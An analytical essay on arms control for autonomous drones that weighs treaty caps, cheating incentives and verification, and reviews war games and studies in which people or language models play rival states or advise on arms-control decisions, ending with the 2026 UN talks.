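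The temptation to cheat may also grow while a treaty holds. If autonomy alone determines effectiveness, as in the earlier examples, a nation with 2,000 drones at level 5 would raise its score from 1,000 to 2,000 by updating them to level 10. If the cap has led it to build 5,000 drones instead, the same update would raise the score from 2,500 to 5,000. Drones that comply with the treaty would then increase the gain from cheating, much as the chips that accumulate during Gan's pause do.

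Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose attaching a secure processor to an AI chip so that outsiders can verify what the chip is doing without seeing everything else. A nation could use it to show that its drones require a person's approval. The processor could also enforce the rule by blocking forbidden software.

Aarne and Petrie call using chips to verify or enforce limits on weapons "quite speculative". If the chips only report on a state's drones, the state can stop the reports and break the rule at any moment. Chips that enforce the rule would limit the state for longer, but an army might replace them with unrestricted ones when war began. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn a rule such as "a human must approve each attack" into something a processor can check, or how to show a rival that the processor controls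 the weapon without revealing how the weapon works.

They also offer a simple model of when a state would defect from an agreement on AI. Cooperation is worth 1, winning the race that follows a breakdown is worth *V*, and losing it is worth 0. The race ends in a catastrophe for both sides with probability *d*. If the first state to cheat would otherwise win with probability *q*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

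*V*(1 − *d*)*q* < 1

With *V* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1, the agreement is stable if *q* is below 0.74. This seems achievable with fast detection, which keeps *q* close to one half because the rival can start racing almost as soon as the cheat does. But the threshold is very sensitive to *V*, and falls to 0.56 if winning is worth twice as much as cooperating (*V* = 2).

A race for autonomous drones is much less likely to end in a catastrophe on that scale. With *d* = 0.01 and *V* = 2, *q* has to stay below 0.505 to deter cheating, so almost any head start would make cheating worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that in their model defeat by a rival is as bad as a global catastrophe, which may understate the temptation to cheat. But the model also ends at the first violation, so it may leave out some of what states with many years of dealings ahead of them would lose by cheating.

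Random checks can still help before drones leave the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing one in every thousand devices, which would give a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered devices. The same arithmetic applies to drones in service. If 50 drones in a fleet of 5,000 run forbidden software and inspectors pick 100 at random, they have about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one, as long as nobody changes the software before the inspection.

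A check that works only in peacetime has some value too. If both armies can show that their drones near a disputed border currently need approval to fire, they are less likely to start a war by accident. But this doesn't limit what the drones could do a month into a war, so it removes little of the incentive to build them. For a lasting limit on the race, negotiators would do better to restrict something that takes years to change and that outsiders can count, such as the number of drones of a certain size.

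### If only one side complies

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* that the United States and China would not comply equally with an AI treaty. They say American law would make the United States keep it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that China didn't. They add that China would gain by slowing down its rivals because it is behind in some of the most important technologies. They think inspectors could do little about this, since the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with "no inspectable change in inventory". They want the United States to deny China the technology instead.

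In a drone race, a country that obeys a limit while its rival cheats could lose its lead. If the hegemon keeps 2,000 drones at level 5 and the rising nation secretly upgrades its 1,500 drones from level 5 to level 8, the rising nation's score goes from 750 to 1,200 and passes the hegemon's 1,000. Wilmes could test this in the TNO model by applying the cap to the hegemon alone.

In the inspection game, suppose journalists, courts and Congress give China an 80 per cent chance of learning about American cheating, while the United States has a 20 per cent chance of learning about Chinese cheating. With the earlier threshold of 40 per cent, only the United States would comply. China would not comply because its chance of being caught is too low, but better monitoring could raise that chance. Coe and Vaynman point out that if monitoring is good enough to expose cheating at once, neither side has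 to trust the other's intentions. However, the more closed state is also likely to fear inspections more.

Nuclear history partly supports both sides. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Under weaker systems, international inspectors who concentrated on declared nuclear sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to building a bomb before governments strengthened the rules. This record leaves out any violation that nobody discovered, and nuclear material is easier to measure than software. Dodge and Hochberg's complaint that the Soviet Union often broke its agreements is compatible with Baker's finding, because a state can cheat and get caught.

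Their other main example, Germany after the First World War, supports a different conclusion from theirs. They say that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the will to act. In terms of the inspection game, *p* was high and *L* was close to zero. Better inspectors would not have helped, but a response agreed in advance might have.

Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also needs much of the same monitoring. They say that computing power, model weights and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped, yet they want strict controls on chips, including those already in use abroad. A government that can track chips well enough to keep them from China can also help to count them under a treaty. Their argument is stronger for the software that runs on those chips, and software matters most for a treaty on weapon autonomy.

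## What happens when people or language models play the states?

In a model built from equations, states can make only the moves that the modeler wrote in. In the TNO model, a nation under an autonomy cap can build more drones, but it can't offer to accept inspections in return for a later start date. People playing the two governments can make that offer, although the other side may misread it.

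Results from a few dozen sessions are much less certain than results from 1,000 runs. With 43 sessions, chance can move a percentage by about 15 points. If treaties survived in 12 of 20 sessions with inspectors and in 8 of 20 without, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Negotiating over killer robots

In October 2016, the London think tank Chatham House brought together 25 experts for two days to simulate negotiations over rules on autonomous weapons. In the scenario, described in *Transatlantic Rifts* (Parakilas and Wickett, 2017), China responds to a naval defeat by Vietnam by sending autonomous aircraft against the base at Cam Ranh Bay, killing many civilians, including staff at a Red Cross clinic. Participants played the United States, Israel and five European countries, along with arms makers, campaigners, the EU, the UN and NATO. They had to accept, amend or reject a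 draft code of conduct.

None of the governments would consider even a moratorium on developing or using the weapons. They also objected to "metrics" for evaluating how the weapons perform. Hsu explains in the Discover magazine article *Any Ban on Killer Robots Faces a Tough Sell* that they saw independent evaluation as a threat to their industrial and military security. The governments eventually agreed on a text, but the campaigners considered it toothless.

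When the campaigners announced that 20 more countries, including Japan and South Korea, would support a ban, the American team hardened its position. It thought matching China's weapons was even more important if two allies within China's reach were willing to give up such weapons. This reaction would have been hard to get from a two-nation model.

Hsu concludes that most countries are unlikely to abandon their killer-robot programmes, but one session is weak evidence for that. Nobody played China, so the Americans couldn't trade a limit on their own weapons for a limit on Chinese ones. The organisers had also secretly told the American and British governments in the game that the United States had a similar prototype. A team without that prototype might have been keener on a moratorium, but finding out would have taken more sessions.

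### Racing for advanced AI

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about a race for AI that would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players, but five conference games had 20 to 60. Two teams play the United States and China, and two play technology companies. In each turn, which represents two years, a team chooses two policy actions and divides up its research effort. It can keep either secret. A facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice.

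Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the most advanced AI jointly. When one did, the facilitator could ask each party privately whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the parties had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity cheated anyway.

This is a useful warning about models in which everyone complies, but it is little evidence of how well inspections work. The game's rules set the link between verification and cheating, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report how often agreements failed under strong and weak verification. Asking players privately about cheating may also give them the idea.

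The games did not systematically test export limits either, but players often fought over chips. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions towards Taiwan, and the Chinese military seized the island's chip factories. Cutting off chips slowed AI progress without stopping it and made the teams trust each other less. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing first. In the TNO model, denial never provokes such a reaction.

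Autonomous weapons came up mainly in deals between the American government and its companies. In quite a few games, the companies agreed to develop them in return for resources or favourable policies. The facilitators also noticed that building up conventional military power was less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because rivals could see conventional forces growing. A software update that makes drones more autonomous is closer to a cyber build-up, because it is harder for rivals to see.

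These lessons come from the three people who helped design the game, ran it and wrote about it. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games. They also designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fell behind. The players were mostly from Europe and the United States, and many already worked on AI or were training to. The simulated China often behaved more consistently than the simulated United States, which showed how these players imagined China.

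### Other exercises with people

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games held in early 2023 with players who had at least ten years of experience in national security. The organisers randomly varied what the players knew about a rival's use of AI, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. In the TNO model, by contrast, a nation wants more drones when its rival has better ones. Both results could be right, because handling a crisis is different from planning a defence budget, and a modest effect is easy to miss in a small number of games.

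*Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand, 2021) describes six exercises that the UN's disarmament research institute held with 198 experts from 75 countries. For each of four attacks in a land war, the experts chose how much human control to keep at five steps: finding the target, tracking it, making the final checks, firing and assessing the result. Their choices depended on factors such as the target, the surroundings and the risk to civilians.

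The exercises reveal a problem with giving each weapon a single level of autonomy, although they included no treaty or arms race. A drone might search for targets without supervision but need a person's approval to fire. A treaty that capped autonomy at level 5 would have to specify whether the cap applied to searching, firing or both.

Verification made agreement harder in a mock treaty negotiation that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation ran for students. The American delegation was told that Congress would expect robust verification, but that American companies would need protection from foreign inspectors. Several participants said they could have agreed fairly easily if their home governments hadn't been involved. Most models in this field treat each state as a single player, so they leave out such conflicts within a state.

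### Language models as rival states

An early study with language models, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), simulated eight invented nations over 14 days, with one model playing all eight in each simulation. The researchers ran each of five models, all now long out of date, ten times in each of three scenarios, for 150 simulations. One scenario was neutral, one began with an invasion and one began with a cyberattack. The nations chose from 27 actions, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike.

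Average military capacity rose with every model in every scenario, even though the nations could disarm and would have gained political stability by doing so. In rare cases, the build-up ended in nuclear war. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without safety training, was much more violent than the others, and about 7 per cent of its actions were nuclear.

Rivera and colleagues call this pattern an arms race, but it is a very simple one. One action immediately adds a point of military capacity and another immediately removes one, so the result mostly shows that the models chose to add points more often than to remove them. A nation that disarmed did so alone, with no guarantee that its rivals would follow. The instructions also gave some nations conflicting aims, even in the neutral scenario. The study therefore shows that these models rarely disarmed unilaterally, but it does not show whether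 they would have kept a treaty.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game. In each round, the players choose to attack or do nothing, with payoffs ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. Four models each played 20 games of every version, for a total of 320:

| Version | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
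| Three players, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two players who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two players who can send messages, unknown number of rounds | 42.5% |

Chupilkin interprets the second row as support for the theory that a world with more great powers is less stable. But a third player also adds another chance for somebody to attack. If each player independently attacks with a probability of 41 per cent, at least one attacks in 65 per cent of two-player games and 79 per cent of three-player games. The models were not equally aggressive, which makes the expected rise somewhat smaller, but the extra chance of an attack could still explain much of the observed rise.

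Nearly all the attacks in the two-player games of unknown length came in the first round, with or without messages, but players could read each other's messages only from the second round. The messages themselves therefore can't explain the drop from 65 to 42.5 per cent. The models must have behaved more peacefully because their instructions mentioned a way to communicate. They might have had sensible expectations about later rounds, or just responded to more cooperative wording.

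### Questions about arms control

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight language models for advice on nuclear policy. In 25 of the 151 scenarios, a state must decide whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM advised against cooperation in 72 per cent of its answers and Gemini in 69 per cent, while ERNIE favoured it in 59 per cent and GPT in 56 per cent. A model's restraint in the crisis scenarios did not reliably predict its support for arms control. Claude, for example, was among the least forceful models in a crisis but rejected arms control more often than five of the other seven.

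The researchers asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In the arms-control scenarios, all five answers agreed for 65 per cent of the questions, compared with about 6 per cent expected from coin tosses. Even so, a government that asked only once would often get advice that the same model might contradict on the next try.

The models' answers also depended on the options they were given. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of the arms-control questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Real treaties contain many conditions, such as inspections or a right to withdraw, so a model that rejects cooperation in a yes-or-no question may not be opposed to arms control.

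In the *GT-HarmBench* case about a limit on strike drones, where the model plays a defence minister, Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate deployment and Claude Opus 4.5 chose the limit. The same difference appeared across 490 prisoner's dilemmas, where Claude Opus 4.5 made the cooperative choice 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. The average for all 15 models was 47 per cent.

But when the researchers removed the stories and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91 per cent of the time on average. Much of the cooperation therefore depended on how the researchers described the situation.

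The researchers also tested several kinds of agreement by adding a description of each to the instructions. Across all types of game, six models made the choices that were best for both sides 62 per cent of the time without any agreement. Binding contracts raised this by only 3 percentage points, while a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side raised it by 31. The mediator's success may partly be because language models are good at following recommendations, which governments might be less likely to do.

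Contracts and messages made outcomes worse in games of chicken, in which each side wants the other to back down but both lose badly if neither does. Mutual disasters rose from 6 per cent of games to 38 per cent with contracts and 26 per cent with messages, because models that expected their rival to back down often pressed ahead. A promise of restraint could have the same effect in a real crisis if only one side believes the promise binds the other.

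### From a model's choice to a government's

A language model has no voters, generals or budget, and it loses nothing if the country it plays loses. So when Grok accelerates and Claude holds back, we learn how those two models behave but not what a defence minister would do.

Comparing models with people on the same task is a better test. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), national security experts and language models played the same crisis between the United States and China, recommending a response and setting rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and its crew's training. Jensen and colleagues report that the models could be more aggressive than the experts. They also summarise *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which newer models led opposing states through nuclear crises. Those models sometimes reduced their violence under pressure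 but never made concessions or withdrew. Claude's 98 per cent cooperation in short dilemmas therefore doesn't reliably predict how a model would behave in a long crisis.

The models' tendencies matter directly if governments ask the models for advice. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said people will remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence which options those people consider. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 could give officials opposite advice about drone limits, and the officials might not realise that the advice depended on which model they asked.

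The more cooperative advice can be worse for the state that receives it. *GT-HarmBench* scores choices by the total benefit to both sides, but a state that limits its drones while its rival accelerates gets its worst outcome. When different models played each other, the scores fell by 6 points on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models. Before recommending either option, a good adviser would ask how the state could detect cheating.

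### Which studies tested a policy?

| Study | What changed between sessions or prompts | Role of treaties, export limits and inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Parakilas and Wickett | Nothing, as there was one session | Players negotiated over one draft code |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | The players and their decisions | Treaties, chip blockades and verification arose during play |
| CSIS | Knowledge of the rival's AI | Not varied |
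| *Human vs. Machine* | Weapon accuracy and crew training | Not varied |
| Rivera and colleagues | The model and the starting scenario | Not varied; the study observed escalation |
| Chupilkin | Number of players, known ending, messages | Not varied |
| Jensen and colleagues | The model, the scenario and the state it advised | Models accepted or rejected agreements |
| *GT-HarmBench* | The model, the wording and the type of agreement | Contracts, penalties and a mediator, but no separate test of inspections |

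None of these studies compared the same rivalry with and without an export limit, or with strong and weak inspections. A direct test would have teams negotiate the same drone treaty, with inspectors in a randomly chosen half of the sessions. If inspections raised the share of surviving treaties from 40 to 60 per cent, the organisers would need about 95 sessions of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference. At the rate Intelligence Rising has been played, those 190 sessions would take about 17 years. Researchers could use language models to find out which treaty terms seem to matter most, then test only those terms with people.

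## Do real weapons programmes and treaty talks resemble the simulated ones?

Wilmes and van Waas have China in mind as the rising nation, but that nation's economy in the TNO model is worth at most $2 trillion at the start. China's economy reached about that size in 2004, when the American economy was worth about $12 trillion, which is also within the model's range. By 2025, China's economy was almost two-thirds as large as the American one, whereas with midpoint values the simulated rising nation's economy is only a little over a third the size of the hegemon's after 30 years. China can therefore afford a much longer and more expensive race than most of the simulated rivals.

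### Is there an arms race?

By Wilmes's definition, the United States and China aren't in an arms race. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI puts American military spending at about 3.4 per cent of GDP in both 2019 and 2024, and Chinese spending at about 1.7 per cent in both years. To meet the definition, the American share would have had to pass 5.1 per cent or the Chinese share 2.6 per cent. Russia and Poland did pass the threshold over those five years. Russia's share rose from about 4 to 7 per cent and Poland's from about 2 to 4 per cent, mostly because of the war in Ukraine.

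President Trump proposed a US defence budget of $1.5 trillion for fiscal 2027, about 50 per cent more than the year before. That would be roughly 4.5 per cent of GDP. If the starting point is 3.4 per cent, even this increase would fall short of the threshold.

Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) reaches the same conclusion using a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace. Wallace found that military spending normally grows by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation. In an arms race, rivalry pushes growth above 10 per cent a year in two or more countries at once. China's official defence budget has recently grown by about 7 per cent a year, which is above the normal rate but well below Wallace's threshold for an arms race.

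Scharre also argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that armies are adopting it as other organisations do. He cites an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or 0.7 per cent of its budget. Doubling that sum would barely change the Pentagon's total spending.

That 2020 estimate is now out of date. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, and more than $50 billion for drones and autonomous warfare in fiscal 2027. The three figures cover different categories, and Congress doesn't have to grant what the Pentagon requests. Still, the 2027 request is more than 3 per cent of the proposed budget, and an increase of that size is hard to describe as ordinary modernisation.

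Total defence spending is also a poor measure of a race in cheap weapons. If an army moved $10 billion from tanks to drones that cost $1,000 each, it could buy ten million drones without raising its total spending. Neither Wallace's test nor Wilmes's would detect this build-up, though a rival would certainly notice it.

The United States seems to be spending on autonomy at a pace consistent with an arms race, and Pentagon officials justified the Replicator programme by pointing to the size of China's forces. A race would also require China to match that pace, and it is much less clear whether it is doing so because it doesn't publish a comparable figure for autonomous weapons.

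Scharre is worried whatever the answer is, because he thinks the rivalry is a security dilemma in which armies may automate more and more to match each other's speed, or deploy systems before testing them properly. His example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. To meet its schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so an army can cut corners even without pressure from a rival.

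### How fast is autonomy reaching the battlefield?

Recent wars have involved a few weapons that may choose their own targets and a very large number of drones piloted by people. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that forces in Libya had used Turkish Kargu-2 drones in 2020, and that these could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. That ability would put the V2U at level 7 or above, but the claim comes from Russia's enemy and doesn't show how well the drone works.

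A more common kind of autonomy covers only the last part of a flight. The operator locks on to a target in the video feed, and the drone then steers itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person chose the target, this is level 5 at most. In July 2025, the drone software company Auterion said it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. If each kit raised one drone to level 5 and all the others stayed at level 1, the average level would be only 1.03. Other companies supply similar kits, so the true average is probably higher, but it still reflects little of what has changed.

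Systems in the TNO model last between 5 and 30 years, so old technology holds down a fleet's average level for a long time, but a small attack drone usually flies only one mission. If an army uses up its drones every two months, it can replace a level-1 fleet with a level-5 fleet in that time, as long as factories can make enough kits. A late treaty would then take effect in months instead of decades, but a country that broke it could also upgrade its whole fleet in months.

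The model's procurement delay of 2 to 10 years is too long for these drones, since Auterion promised its kits within about six months. It fits peacetime programmes better. Replicator began in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of systems within two years, but reportedly delivered only hundreds in that time. The US Air Force ordered prototypes of an uncrewed fighter in 2024 and hopes to field the aircraft by the end of the decade. A better model would have at least two kinds of weapon, one that takes years to buy and lasts for decades, and another that takes months to buy and lasts for days.

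AI also affects who dies in a war without making any weapon more autonomous. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, describes the missile that destroyed a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead. The paper attributes the strike to old data in Maven, an American targeting system made by Palantir, which still listed the school as a military site. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. If the paper's account is right, a machine helped to identify the target and people accepted the result, which a cap at level 5 would have allowed.

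### What rivals learn from smaller wars

The TNO model has only two countries, and they never fight. Much of the real progress in drone autonomy has come from wars that weren't between the United States and China. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) treats such wars as testing grounds that show which systems work against a real enemy. The countries backing each side learn from the results, which gives their rivals a reason to respond. Such wars are common. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 active conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most since their records began in 1946.

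Kempkey and colleagues report that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge in this way. A design can also reach the other side, as that of the Iranian Shahed-136 attack drone did. Russia began using the drone against Ukraine in 2022 and then built its own version. By December 2025, the American military had sent a drone modelled on the Shahed to the Middle East. The basic Shahed flies to coordinates that a person has set, so its spread is not an example of autonomy spreading.

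Kempkey and colleagues judge it "likely" that smaller wars will speed up military competition in AI. On the British intelligence scale they use, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75 per cent. They make no claim about the size of this effect. They also say the effect on the risk of a war between great powers depends partly on whether the new weapons favour attack or defence.

Kempkey and colleagues' evidence for the spread of skills to armed groups is mixed. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. The press later reported that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had been increasing long before those reports. Kempkey and colleagues conclude that human skill has spread from war zones to such groups so far, but knowledge of AI has not.

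In the TNO model, each nation has its own curve for progress in AI, and neither learns from anyone else. In practice, a third country's war could speed up both nations' progress at once, and the nation that supplied that country's weapons and got the combat data back would probably gain the most. That would make a denial strategy harder, because the hegemon might stop a rival from hiring engineers or buying sensors but couldn't easily stop it from studying an ally's war.

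### What the UN talks have produced

Governments have discussed limits mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

On 4 September 2026, the expert group in the UN talks on autonomous weapons adopted a report listing elements for a possible agreement, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group's chair called the result "monumental" when he presented it the following week, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria told the same meeting that a few delegations had made late changes and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions,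 and wanted each state to decide how to keep weapons under human control. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report left out some of the group's progress but was good enough to start negotiations.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November without an agreement to start negotiating a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia were among the major military powers that opposed it. Instead, the expert group will draft an "instrument" in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

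The opponents conceded more than they had to by agreeing to two years of drafting, but that schedule means the UN Secretary-General's target, set in 2023, of a treaty by 2026 has failed. In September, China asked for a mandate that everyone could accept but did not call for a binding treaty. The two countries that most resemble the nations in the TNO model have therefore not offered each other any cap.

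The General Assembly doesn't need consensus, so supporters of a treaty do better there. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold more talks on autonomous weapons. A year later it passed another resolution 164 to 6, with the United States joining Russia in opposition. These resolutions add political pressure but aren't legally binding.

Voluntary declarations haven't been much better at getting the leading powers to join. The United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI in 2023, and dozens of countries joined, but China and Russia did not. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a set of principles for military AI. The United States and China were among those that declined.

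### The UN text and a level-5 cap

The treaty in the TNO model and the text in Geneva differ on almost every point that matters to the simulation:

| | Cap in the TNO model | UN text so far |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Both nations | Nobody yet; later, perhaps, the states that accept a binding agreement |
| What it limits | How autonomous new weapons can be | Mainly how armies use autonomous weapons |
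| When it starts | Year 0, year 15, or when either fleet averages level 5 | No date; drafting runs until 2028 |
| Who checks | Nobody, because both nations always comply | Each state reviews its own weapons and investigates its own incidents |

The draft that the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons (GGE on LAWS) discussed in December 2025 would prohibit autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war, and any use whose effects a commander can't anticipate and limit. It also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure this, states should limit the weapon's types of target, area of operation, mission duration and number of attacks. They should also be able to switch it off in time or make it disable itself, and should prevent it from significantly changing its own mission.

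An army might send a drone to hunt for tanks in an empty stretch of desert, with a limit of two hours and three attacks, and let it select each tank and fire without human approval. This could well satisfy the draft, because people set the limits in advance, but it would break a level-5 cap. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye said in September that it reads the adopted text as allowing autonomous functions within a mission that a person has authorised, without requiring constant direct human control. On that reading, both nations in the TNO model could keep moving towards level 10.

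Later drafts weakened some of the limits. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that the July 2026 draft dropped a rule that autonomous weapons may attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC wanted the rule restored because the status of other targets can change. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be carrying commuters by the time the weapon finds it. The draft also lacked a ban on weapons that target people. Even so, the ICRC considered it strong enough to begin negotiations and praised its requirements for realistic testing and predictable behaviour.

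The group adopted a broad definition in September. It covers any combination of weapons and other technology that can attack without an operator, so a drone that can switch between manual and autonomous modes would seem to count even when a person approves every shot. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that a radar, a computer and a missile launcher might work together in one attack and with other equipment in the next, so it may be impossible to know in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon. A real cap would first need a rule for what counts as a system.

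The start date is easier to compare. A protocol to the CCW takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it. The most recent one, on unexploded munitions, was adopted in 2003 and took effect three years later. If governments adopted a binding protocol at the end of 2028 and it took equally long, it would take effect in late 2031.

That could still be early enough to resemble the model's early cap, which prevents the most races. The cap's effect in the model depends on whether fleets have passed the limit when it takes effect, and most drones are still far below level 5. But single-use drones could pass it within months of a software breakthrough, so governments may have less time than they would expect from the current average.

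Under the December draft, nobody outside a state would check its compliance, so a state could falsely report that its weapons had passed legal review. The draft directs states to investigate possible violations themselves and encourages them to exchange practices on legal reviews, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

### Fewer new agreements with inspectors

Weak oversight is common in arms control. Wan and colleagues used a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements, dated from 1817 to 2021, into four groups by strength of oversight. In the strictest group, an independent body can check what states report. In the second, states report but nobody verifies the reports. In the third, members can only raise concerns with each other. The fourth group has no oversight and is the largest, with nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, or about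 50.

They also found that governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of the last two was New START, which expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The counts are rough because Wan and colleagues made them during a two-day research event. Their examples of independent verification include the INF and START treaties, under which the two superpowers inspected each other, and the SALT agreements, which relied on each side's own satellites and other intelligence. The figure of zero for the 2000s also depends on how the database classifies agreements. The 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires members to accept international nuclear inspections, which seems to count as independent verification.

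Inspections can continue even when countries sign fewer new agreements. Inspectors still work under the Chemical Weapons Convention of the 1990s, which doesn't need replacing every decade. The loss of agreements that had worked is stronger evidence of decline. The INF Treaty ended in 2019, and now that New START has ended too, no treaty lets American and Russian inspectors count each other's warheads.

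Wan and colleagues give two explanations for the earlier success. The first is that verification requires mutual trust at a time when both sides are vulnerable. The second is that the most durable systems came from adversaries who had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to detect it. The second is more convincing, because states that trusted each other would have less need for inspectors. It also partly fits autonomous weapons, since satellites can't show what a drone's software allows it to do. But governments don't yet fear a rival's secret software upgrade as much as they feared a hidden nuclear missile.

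Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states stop waiting for consensus and copy the Oslo Process, which produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Starting in 2007, a group of governments agreed on the goal in advance, set a two-year deadline, allowed decisions by vote and included campaigners. By Wan and colleagues' count, 111 states signed the convention. The United States, Russia and China did not, and both Russia and Ukraine have since used cluster munitions. Wan and colleagues argue that the convention still damages the reputation of countries that use the weapons, which may be true. Lithuania nevertheless left the convention in March 2025 because it feared Russia.

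A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could start sooner than one that needs American and Russian consent. It would leave both nations in the TNO model without a cap, so the simulated treaties don't show what effect it would have. Its members could refuse to sell parts for fully autonomous weapons or to let allies base such weapons on their territory. The leading powers might react badly, as the American team did in the Chatham House exercise when Japan and South Korea backed a ban.
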